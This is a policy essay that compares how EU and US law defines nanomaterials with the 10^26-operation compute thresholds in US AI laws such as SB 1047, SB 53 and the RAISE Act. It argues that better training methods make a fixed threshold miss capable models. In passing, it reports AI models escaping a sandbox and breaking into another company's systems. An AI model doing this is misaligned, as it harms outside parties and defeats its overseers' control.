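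Such a powder is possible. If the large spheres in the earlier example were 2,000 nanometres across instead of 1,000, the small ones would make up more than 99.8 per cent of the particles, but the surface area would be only about 4 square metres per cubic centimetre, so the 2022 text would exclude the powder. Mixtures with two such different sizes may be rare among real products. If they are, the text excludes few such products and saves many companies an expensive particle count.

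The most disputed change was fixing the threshold at 50 per cent. Non-governmental organisations wanted lawmakers to keep the option of a lower threshold, since a small share of nanoparticles may still do harm. The French health and safety agency, ANSES (2023), called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken health and environmental protection.

The Commission answered that no EU law had ever used the option, although France had put it in the decree for its national register of nanomaterials. Regulators could still act on materials outside the definition. For example, the European Food Safety Authority has guidance for assessing ingredients that contain some nanoparticles but don't meet the legal definition. This is a fair answer for food, because an authority examines new ingredients before anyone sells them, but it is weaker where regulators look closely only at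 what the definition covers.

### Different definitions in different laws

Three EU regulations adopted the core of the 2011 text. The first, in 2012, covered biocides such as disinfectants and wood preservatives. The second, on medical devices, followed in 2017 and began to apply in May 2021. The third was REACH, the main EU law on chemicals, which requires companies to register the substances they make or import. Since January 2020, amendments to REACH have also required companies to give information about the nanoscale forms of a substance. The amendments took effect more than fifteen years after the British inquiry pointed out the gap in the rules for familiar chemicals sold as nanoparticles.

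The cosmetics law of 2009 is older than the Commission's definition and differs from it on several points. It covers intentionally manufactured material that is insoluble or persists in the body and has an external dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nanometres. It does not require a minimum share of particles in that range, such as the Commission's 50 per cent. The law on novel foods has no such threshold either, and it too covers only "engineered" nanomaterials. An insoluble grain of manufactured silica, several micrometres wide and full of nanoscale pores, is therefore a nanomaterial in a face cream but not under the Commission's recommendation. A natural clay made of very thin plates may meet the Commission's definition but not the one in the cosmetics law, because it is not manufactured.

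The 2022 recommendation has done little to align these laws. In April 2024 the European Parliament objected to a measure that would have changed the definition for novel foods. In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre noted that several laws, including REACH, still used the Commission's 2011 definition. A manufacturer that sells one pigment for both paint and lipstick may therefore have to apply two definitions, both different from the Commission's current one.

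The Commission did make future updates easier. It now advises lawmakers to cite its latest definition instead of copying the text, so that one revision would change every law that cites it. Those laws would stay up to date, but their scope could change without a new vote on them. (The EU's AI Act instead gives the Commission power to amend the Act's compute threshold.) The review also recommended leaving the nanomaterial definition unchanged for at least five years, until mid-2027, to give lawmakers time to adopt it.

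### The Environmental Protection Agency's reporting rule

The United States never had a common legal definition of nanomaterials for its agencies to adopt. In *Settling into the midstream*, the political scientist Bosso (2016) describes how nanomaterials reached the market under decades-old statutes, agency routines and court decisions. He thought fundamental reform unlikely without a crisis. Each agency therefore worked out what its existing powers allowed.

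The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires a company to notify the agency before it makes a new chemical. But in January 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a known chemical is not new if its molecules are the same, which left a gap much like the European one. That month it launched a voluntary programme that asked companies to send in what they knew about their nanoscale materials.

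Few companies responded. A year later the agency had received information from 29 companies and trade associations about 123 materials. It estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale had not been reported. Only four companies had agreed to join the more demanding half of the programme, which involved developing new data.

The EPA then proposed a compulsory rule in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes the rule as the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials. Chemical Processing's *Report Your Nanoscale Materials* calls it the end of a ten-year effort.

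The EPA's (2017) rule covers chemicals that are solid at room temperature, include particles of 1 to 100 nanometres, and are made to have "unique and novel properties". It exempts those in which such particles make up less than 1 per cent of the weight. Companies had to report once on each separate form of a material already in production, and once on each new form before starting to make it. The reports include information on production, exposure and known effects on health and the environment.

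The rule filled the worst gap in the voluntary programme by making reporting mandatory. But companies only had to report information they already had and did not have to run new tests, so a company that had never studied its material's toxicity had little to report about it. Each report also describes a material at one moment, and a company does not have to file again merely because its sales have grown.

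The rule made it hard to tell who had to report. It kept the novelty criterion that the Commission had rejected as unenforceable, and left each manufacturer to judge first whether its own product was novel. It also counted variants of a material as separate forms if they differed enough in, for example, size, shape or coating. The EPA published its final guidance in August 2017, on the day the rule took effect. The law firm Wiley's *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* found that deciding whether to report was "still not straightforward".

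The European and American tests can give different results for the same powder. If 50-nanometre spheres make up 1 per cent of the example powder's weight, it just misses the EPA's exemption, and its maker has to report it if it was designed for some novel property. At half a per cent, the EPA exempts the powder, but it is still a nanomaterial in Europe because almost 98 per cent of its particles are nanoparticles. A pigment that factories have made the same way for decades could also be a nanomaterial in Europe but not be novel enough for the EPA to require a report.

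### The Food and Drug Administration's two questions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco, chose not to write a legal definition. In guidance for industry, the FDA (2014) said that it would ask two questions about a product:

- Has somebody engineered the material or product to have an external dimension, or an internal or surface structure, of about 1 to 100 nanometres?
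- If not, has somebody engineered it to have properties or effects that come from its size, at any size up to 1,000 nanometres?

A yes to either question means that the agency and the manufacturer may need to look more closely at the product's safety, effectiveness or legal status, not that the product is dangerous. The guidance is not legally binding. The word "engineered" excludes proteins, microbes and other naturally small things, as well as incidental nanoparticles in conventionally made food.

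The second question partly answers Maynard's objection, because it concerns what a material does. The FDA knew of no size above 100 nanometres at which new properties stop appearing in all materials, so it chose 1,000 nanometres as a practical limit for screening and warned that size could matter above that too. It also declined to set a minimum share of particles, saying it lacked an adequate basis for one and could not yet tell whether number, weight or surface area was the best measure. The Commission had faced the same lack of evidence in 2011 but set a threshold anyway, because its definition had to work in binding laws.

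| | Size | Minimum amount | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2022 | 1 to 100 nm | 50 per cent of particles | Solid particles of any origin |
| EU cosmetics law | 1 to 100 nm, including internal structure | None | Intentionally made; insoluble or persistent |
| EPA, 2017 | 1 to 100 nm | 1 per cent of weight | Solid; made for "unique and novel properties" |
| FDA, 2014 | About 1 to 100 nm, or up to 1,000 nm | None | Engineered; above 100 nm, effects that come from size |

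The FDA can be vague about medicines because it examines each new drug before it goes on sale, and reviewers can ask for whatever data they want. It does not review most cosmetics this way. For products that it does not review in advance, the guidance urges companies to consult the agency early, but they can usually go ahead without doing so. Two open-ended questions also give a manufacturer less certainty than a percentage would, even an arbitrary one.

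The approach has worked best for drugs. The FDA's *Nanotechnology—Over a Decade of Progress and Innovation* (2020) counts more than 600 applications for human medicines containing nanomaterials since 1970, four years before Taniguchi first used the word "nanotechnology". Half came in the ten years before the report. More than a third were for liposomes, tiny bubbles of fatty molecules that carry a drug through the body. Liposomes are soft, so they would probably fail the European requirement that particles be solid. The Commission added that requirement partly because droplets and similar structures do not keep a fixed size.

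Bosso asked whether rules about "nano" should apply to what a substance is made of, how its properties differ from those of the bulk material, or what people use it for. He suspected that use would matter most in the end, and that "nano" might then not be a very useful category. The FDA has moved partly in that direction by issuing separate guidance on liposome drugs, its first on a particular type of nanomaterial. In it, the FDA could tell manufacturers what to submit on chemistry, manufacturing and labelling, which it could not have done for everything smaller than 1,000 nanometres.

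## Whether the split helped or hindered governance

The scientists and officials who pushed molecular manufacturing out of official nanotechnology mainly wanted to protect the rest of the field. They had watched European consumers reject genetically modified food and feared the same would happen to nanotechnology. Bosso reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology published between 2003 and 2013 and found that the early ones repeatedly compared it with genetically modified food. In 2004, for example, Kristen Kulinowski warned fellow technologists that they ignored public concerns "at their own peril".

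The strategy seems to have achieved its own aims. The public never turned against nanotechnology, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the NNI's annual funding grew fourfold from 2001 to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010. But public acceptance and the growth in funding might both have happened without it.

### Funding and public fear

Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $1.1 billion in 2005, while Joy's essay and *Prey* were making grey goo famous, which suggests that the association with molecular manufacturing did not threaten the programme's support. The House vote of May 2003 is better evidence. Members approved the nanotechnology bill by 405 to 19 while it still contained the study of molecular manufacturing, so the subject turned few members against the bill. Defenders of the split could argue that Congress felt comfortable because chemists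 such as Smalley had already called assemblers impossible. That may be part of the explanation, but the bill could have lost many more votes and still passed.

Surveys suggest that most people had no strong fear of nanotechnology to calm. In the 2004 British survey, only 29 per cent had heard of it. Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys in 2009 and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one. About 44 per cent were unsure.

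Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, says that the outcry academics had expected never came and that public awareness stayed low. She leaves open whether this was despite public engagement or because of it. Her comparison with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed DNA, suggests that neither the engagement nor the split may have mattered much. That field had no equivalent of Drexler, Joy's essay or Crichton's novel, so its scientists had no grey goo to disown, and the public took little notice of it either.

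Much of the fear was among experts. Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, a doctoral thesis on nanotechnology safety in Europe, borrows the scholar Arie Rip's term "nanophobia-phobia" for scientists' fear of a public panic. The public stayed calm even in 2006, when about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Government scientists later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

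A few opponents were violent, and official reassurance did not reach them. In 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a Mexican university. The anti-technology group that sent it cited grey goo, seven years after Drexler had called the scenario obsolete.

### Safety research and the wait for rules

A better argument for the split is that it turned attention to particles people were already breathing in or putting on their skin. Bosso thinks early talk of nanotechnology as unique and revolutionary helped raise money but was useless for governance. If a technology is unlike anything before it, officials can only wait to see what it does or forbid it until they are certain it is safe. Once scholars began to treat nanoparticles as a new version of a familiar problem, they could draw on experience with asbestos and silica dust. An employer can limit workers' exposure to a powder before anyone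 has proved it is toxic.

But nobody had to stop discussing self-copying machines to study particles. Surber credits the Royal Society's report and the ETC Group's *The Big Down* with giving research on the risks of nanomaterials its lasting momentum. *The Big Down* had warned of both toxic particles and runaway replication.

Funding for safety research was also modest. The 2005 and 2010 figures below come from Bosso, and the figures for 2024 onward come from the National Science and Technology Council.

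| Fiscal year | What agencies counted | Millions of dollars | Share of NNI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Environmental, health and safety research | 34.8 | About 3 per cent |
| 2010 | Environmental, health and safety research | 91.6 | About 5 per cent |
| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2.4 per cent |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2.3 per cent |
| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1.1 per cent |

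The recent figures probably overstate spending on safety because "responsible development", unlike the earlier category, includes work on ethical and social questions. The earlier figures were also too high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects that agencies had reported as safety research in 2006 were mainly about something else.

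If the split had freed the government to concentrate on particles, more than a twentieth of the budget would probably go to their safety, although nobody has established the right share and testing a particle may cost less than inventing one. The 2026 request would also end nanotechnology spending at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers at work and spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024.

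In a March 2010 series for AOL News, the journalist Andrew Schneider accused the government of neglecting these risks. The NNI's coordination office replied that safety funding had tripled since 2005 (it had actually grown about 2.6-fold) and called the risk found so far "essentially theoretical". Bosso points out that supporters of synthetic pesticides made much the same argument in 1947, contrasting clear benefits with uncertain harms.

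Binding rules took even longer. After the British report of July 2004, the European Union took about five years to pass its cosmetics law and fifteen and a half years to require data on nanoscale forms under REACH. The EPA took twelve and a half years to issue its reporting rule. Companies kept selling products in the meantime, and a Danish inventory that Surber cites lists more than 5,000 that contain nanomaterials or are advertised as containing them.

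The split probably did little to cause this delay. Bosso blames old laws, especially the American chemicals law of 1976, which let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without systematic testing. A federal court sharply limited the EPA's power over asbestos in 1991, and when Bosso wrote, the agency had not since tried to use the law to remove any substance from the market. Since the EPA could not ban asbestos, it would have struggled to ban nanotubes however nanotechnology was defined. Congress reformed the law in 2016, and Bosso says new nanomaterials were one reason companies and environmental groups supported the change.

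### A category too broad to track hazard

The evidence of harm since 2004 concerns particular materials and shapes. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring like those caused by long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled tubes did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube, MWCNT-7, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It had too little evidence to classify the rest.

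Evidence in people is scarcer. In 2009 doctors in Beijing described seven women with severe lung disease who had worked with a nanoparticle coating. Two of the women died. Other scientists thought fumes in the badly ventilated room could explain the illnesses. No large outbreak of disease has been traced to engineered nanoparticles, but cancers from asbestos typically take decades to appear, so twenty years is too short to rule out similar harm from nanoparticles.

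If the danger depends on the length and stiffness of a nanotube, a regulator learns little from hearing that it is a nanomaterial. The category is also hard to measure. Surber cites a survey of companies in which estimates of nanoscale silicon dioxide production ranged from less than one ton a year to more than 100,000, because people disagree about where the nanoscale material ends and the ordinary one begins. Nobody can use figures like these to estimate people's exposure to it.

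The definition can also miss materials that worry regulators. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe in food because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The European Union banned it as a food additive the next year. No more than half of the colouring's particles were nanoscale, so it fell outside the usual definition. Regulators caught the problem because they were reviewing a food additive and had guidance for additives containing some small particles.

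Even the narrower category of carbon nanotubes has caused disagreement. Surber and colleagues studied a dispute that began when ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit, added them to its "Substitute It Now" list of chemicals it wants companies to replace. Scientists debated the decision in a journal, where one side wanted companies to find substitutes as a precaution and the other said developers were already being careful. Both sides appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act on a plausible danger before anyone has proved it. The dispute did not change the legal status of nanotubes.

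The broad definition of nanotechnology makes more sense as a way to organise research money. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that nanotechnology is better understood as a "socio-political project" than as a new scientific field. A broad category makes such a project look impressive. The Congressional Research Service repeats a consulting firm's estimate that products using nanotechnology brought in $731 billion in 2012. Products on sale at the time included computer processors, car parts, stain-resistant clothing and sunscreen, which have no hazard in common. *Democratic Technologies*, the 2007 report of Britain's Nanotechnology Engagement Group, found that people discussing nanotechnology often did not agree on what the word meant.

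Bosso expected nanotechnology to fade as a regulatory category once products reached the market. Officials would treat a particle that kills microbes as a pesticide and one that carries medicine to the brain as a drug. People who understand each product's use would then review it, but nobody may be responsible for a material found in all of them.

The broad meaning of nanotechnology made it easy to write a broad law, but did not require one. Lawmakers could have kept the broad definition for grants and used a narrower one for safety. The British inquiry had already suggested concentrating on manufactured particles that are free rather than fixed in a material, which would have matched the danger much more closely. Using the grant definition's size range in safety law caused the clearest problem in the nanotechnology record, and lawmakers could have avoided it without bringing Drexler's machines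 back into the programme.

### Why twenty quiet years prove little

Critics also complain that the split deprived research on molecular manufacturing of funding. The federal programme never gave it a budget category, but some of the necessary techniques advanced anyway. Governments and companies paid for protein design because it is useful in medicine, and for placing atoms in silicon because it may be useful in computing. But there was no sustained funding to combine such techniques into a machine that builds things.

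It isn't clear that the shortage of research funding was bad for governance. Phoenix and Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to make powerful weapons easier to produce. If they were right, slower research gave governments more time to prepare, although it also delayed any benefits of the technology. Someone who fears the technology might therefore welcome the lack of funding and still want somebody to monitor the research.

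The lack of such oversight is harder to defend. Congress ordered one study, and since 2006 no official body has had the job of checking whether the answer has changed. Bosso noted that Congress had long since lost its Office of Technology Assessment, which might have done that job, and that by 2016 federal money for research on nanotechnology's ethical and social effects had mostly ended. He valued the network of experts this money had created. He accepted that even distant and speculative concerns deserve attention, but thought the challenges relevant to public policy were more immediate and familiar. In his view, neither citizens nor political systems are well equipped to plan for distant futures that may never happen.

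No one has built a nanofactory so far, but that does not show that governments were right to ignore the possibility. Most unlikely disasters do not happen, whether or not anyone prepares for them. An uninsured homeowner who goes twenty years without a fire has not shown that insurance would have been a bad buy.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that in 2003 one adviser had put the chance of a working nanofactory within twenty years at 1 per cent, and another had put it at 10 per cent. The first would have expected no nanofactory with a probability of 0.99 and the second with a probability of 0.90. A minister who had trusted them equally should now give the first adviser a probability of being right of

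0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

The minister has learned almost nothing about which of them was right. The difference matters for policy because a 10 per cent chance of cheap, mass-produced weapons would have justified far more preparation than a 1 per cent chance.

Neglect of molecular manufacturing may also have helped to keep it from arriving, and its absence now seems to justify the neglect. A technology is less likely to arrive if governments decline to fund it, so its absence is poor evidence that it was impossible. Drexler's supporters can't use its absence as evidence that more money would have produced it, either.

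It is fairer to judge the decision by what officials knew at the time and what the alternatives would have involved. The 2006 committee had found that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do. That uncertainty made a large programme hard to justify, but it was a good reason to review the field every few years. If an expert review cost $1 million every five years, it would average about 0.01 per cent of the NNI's 2025 budget a year. A review might have revived some of the old hype, but the House vote suggests that the programme could have withstood it. Governments were right to put particles first, but they should have kept reviewing molecular manufacturing, even though nothing has yet gone wrong because they stopped.

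### What scholars have told AI policymakers

Andrew Maynard, who had opposed a regulatory definition of nanomaterials in 2011, later drew a different lesson from nanotechnology for AI. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, he and Sean Dudley credited the field's success to early work with a wide range of people, including activists, educators and others who were not nanotechnology experts, which produced partnerships and shared standards. They thought AI was doing worse, because the White House was mostly consulting company chiefs and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They mentioned grey goo as the existential risk of its day but did not discuss how either technology was defined.

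Their history is plausible, though Maynard is partly judging his own work, since he had co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health effects. It is also hard to tell how much public engagement contributed when so few people were paying attention. The motive for engagement matters too. A National Nanotechnology Initiative workshop summary warns that engagement meant to calm "unreasonable fears" fails to build trust.

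In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) analysed 49 AI policy documents published in Europe and the United States from 2016 to 2018 and drew six lessons for AI from research on emerging technologies in general. Governments should involve civil society as well as companies, do more than correct market failures, aim at social problems as well as growth, and cooperate across borders. They should also use existing work on computer ethics and on Responsible Innovation, an approach in which researchers anticipate the effects of their work and consult the public. Nanotechnology appears only as one of the fields where researchers have tried this approach.

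Ulnicane and colleagues note that the policy documents describe AI in various ways and often mention that it is hard to define. One expert panel argued in 2016 that regulating AI in general would be misguided, partly because "there is no clear definition of AI" and partly because the risks differ widely between uses. Maynard had objected to defining nanomaterials on similar grounds. But Ulnicane and colleagues cite the panel as an example of caution about regulation, and none of their six lessons concerns how to write a definition. Nerlich also leaves legal categories aside and advises people who work on AI to study the stories the public already tells about it.

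Engagement and definition are harder to separate than this advice suggests, because a definition affects whose concerns count as relevant. Ulnicane and colleagues warn that well-organised business interests can capture public forums. The American nanotechnology law of 2003, which Maynard and Dudley praise for its commitment to broad participation, shows another way participation can fail. The House heard the Foresight Institute's request for a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing and voted for one, but the final law changed the study's subject to molecular self-assembly.

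## The American line at 10^26 operations

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy as a temporary threshold in an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights (the finished parameters, which anyone with a copy can run), and how the models had done in safety tests. It told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Until then, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

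At the time, no publicly known model had used that much computation. If a specialised AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a company renting 25,000 of them would need about 116 days and about $140 million to do 10^26 operations. Only a handful of companies could have considered this in 2023.

The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California's legislators had borrowed the 10^26 figure, much as European officials had borrowed the nanometre range from American funding agencies.

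### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, shows that its drafters expected these thresholds to become outdated. The dollar amounts would rise with inflation, and from 2027 a state agency would set the compute thresholds by regulation and update them every year. If the agency was late, the original definition would stay in force until the agency acted.

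The cost test would have drifted too. At the prices supposed above, a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million. If the price of computation halved, the same run would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill, though the model would be just as capable. This would have kept the bill from covering more and more ordinary models as hardware got cheaper, but it would also have exempted any dangerous ones.

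The bill would have required covered companies to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, submit to yearly outside audits and keep a "kill switch", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public "a false sense of security". He added in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

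Newsom objected to the proxy itself but did not propose another measure. The law he signed a year later used the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What SB 53 covers

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured training computation over other measures of what a developer spends, but recommended combining it with further criteria for most purposes. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, paired training computation with a test of the developer's revenue. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

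The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds up its coverage through four definitions:

- A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.
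- A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use at least that much computing power to train it.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

SB 53's first definition leaves out the small, specialised models that Newsom had worried about in his veto. A model trained only on viral genomes lacks the broad training data the definition requires, so SB 53 does not cover it at any size. The law also has no counterpart to the executive order's separate threshold for biological data.

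The second definition counts training that companies do after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards the model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this later stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the usual measure of how well a model predicts text does not depend on this stage. SB 53's total includes this stage, so a company cannot stay under the line by splitting its training in two.

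The third definition protects small firms. For example, a start-up that downloads another company's frontier model and adjusts it for legal work does not become a frontier developer, because the start-up did not perform the more than 10^26 operations used to train the model.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when releasing it, and must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, including those for models they use only inside the company.

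Revenue is a rough measure of whether a company can afford these duties, but a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale has no revenue, so it escapes the heavier duties however large a model it trains.

The duties also apply to individual models. A company that has trained one model above the line does not have to publish a report on another model below it, even if the second is better at hacking. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving the smaller models but does not require it.

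| | Compute test | Money test | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | More than 10^26 until 2027 | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, by regulation |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |

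### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and it also covered some cheaper models made by copying the abilities of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it. The amendments of March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53, with the same compute line and $500 million revenue test, but they give companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois then adopted the same compute line in SB 315.

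AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. This helps explain how the 10^26 threshold spread, since companies already knew it from the executive order and legislators who copied it had one less thing to negotiate.

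The copying also made the line harder to move. If California amends its law, the laws in New York and Illinois stay the same, so a model could count as "frontier" in one state but not in another. European companies that make pigments for both paint and lipstick already have this problem with the term "nanomaterial".

### Yearly advice in place of a rule

An earlier version of SB 53 had a stronger update clause, which let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation to keep up with the technology, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. By September 2025 the sponsors had dropped this provision to answer the bill's opponents. A later Assembly analysis lists it among several concessions, along with dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and excluding foundation models below the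 compute threshold.

The enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and to recommend to the legislature whether and how to update them, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The department can only advise. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's register entry for this duty, gives no end date and lists deadlines up to 2039.

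There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to elected legislators. Companies would find it hard to plan training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if an official could lower the line overnight, and the Attorney General also enforces the law. But a California bill without the two-thirds majority needed for urgent measures normally takes effect the following January, so advice delivered at the start of 2027 would usually not change anyone's duties before 2028. The legislature also does not have to act on the advice, which comes in a yearly report. Newsom's spokesperson was describing that report when she told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

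The law also sets criteria for a good definition. According to its call for public comments, the California Department of Technology must consider comparable federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. It must also consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could check the result.

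These last three aims conflict, so the Department has to choose which to sacrifice. A count of operations is simple, and the developer knows it in advance, but companies normally keep it secret, so outsiders can only guess. A score on a test of hacking ability is easier for outsiders to check, at least once they can use the model, but nobody knows it before training is over.

It will also have to look beyond the comments it collected, because it promised to review only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company, and in December Anthropic published the most important facts about the line.

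### Counting the models above the line

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with the number doubling roughly every thirteen months. A category meant for a few exceptional models would then include a large part of the industry's output.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far less. He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

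In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports, based on a clarification on social media, that the figure includes training after the main run. If so, this comparison uses the law's own measure, and most of the year's Claude models would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post on the forum LessWrong, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above the line, and guesses that several versions of its mid-sized Opus are below it.

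Nesov's earlier guesses show how hard outside checking is. He had used prices and chip numbers to estimate that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure he considered a figure about four times smaller. Checking is hard partly because chips do at least twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. SB 53 counts both kinds of operation equally, so an outsider who knows exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

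The two findings are compatible because they bear on different standards for who belongs in the category. Epoch AI's projection matters if the law is meant to cover the frontier, a small group at the head of the field, while McCandlish's disclosure matters if it is meant to address danger. The legislature mentions both aims in SB 53's opening findings. It wants to follow "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it concedes that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

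Missing capable models is a more serious problem for SB 53 than covering too many. Two hundred models above the line would come from fewer than two hundred companies, since each large developer releases several a year, and the revenue test spares smaller firms the heavier duties. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, but if a capable model falls below the line, the law requires no report on it and the state may never learn that it should have asked about the model.

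McCandlish's statement is also a reason to doubt the projection. If a leading company can advance the frontier with less computation than outsiders thought, fewer than 30 models may be above the line in 2027. The definition would then wrongly include fewer models than people feared, but miss more frontier models.

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, warned that the legal threshold could impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models and miss dangerous ones. In 2030, the current threshold might cover a weak model trained with a lot of computation and exclude a better one trained more efficiently.

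### How less computation comes to do more

The largest cause is better training methods, as researchers find cleaner data, better model designs and better ways to adjust a model's parameters. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of skill at predicting text had been halving about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. When it later used a wide range of tests, it found somewhat faster progress. The newest figure, Nesov's guess from December 2026, is that training methods that became available that year brought a similar gain, roughly threefold.

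Take a gain of three times a year. If t is the number of years since October 2023, a model trained with 10^26 operations matches one that would have needed

10^26 × 3^t

operations with the methods of October 2023.

| Date | What a run of 10^26 operations is worth, at October 2023 efficiency |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1 × 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 3 × 10^26 |
| October 2025 | 9 × 10^26 |
| October 2026 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
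| October 2027 | 8.1 × 10^27 |

A model at the line would therefore have been much more capable when McCandlish spoke than when Biden signed the order. By the same arithmetic, abilities that would have required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would require only a twenty-seventh as many three years later, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A model trained with that many would fall below even the European Union's lower line of 10^25.

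The factor of 27 is uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate put the halving time between five and fourteen months, and over three years those two rates give gains of about 150 times and 6 times. The estimate also came from models built between 2012 and 2023 and covered only text prediction, which is just part of what lawmakers worry about. But even at the slowest of these rates, the level of capability that a fixed line corresponds to would change within a single legislative session.

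Nesov gives an example closer to the line. He treats it as possible that Anthropic trained its Fable 5.0 model with 3 × 10^26 operations. If its methods then became three times as efficient, it could train an equally good model with exactly 10^26. SB 53 would not cover that new model, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Legislators would have to divide the line by three every year to keep it at a constant level of ability, but they would have to raise it to keep it at the frontier, because the largest training runs are growing. No one can update the line sensibly until someone decides whether it is meant to mark a level of ability or the frontier.

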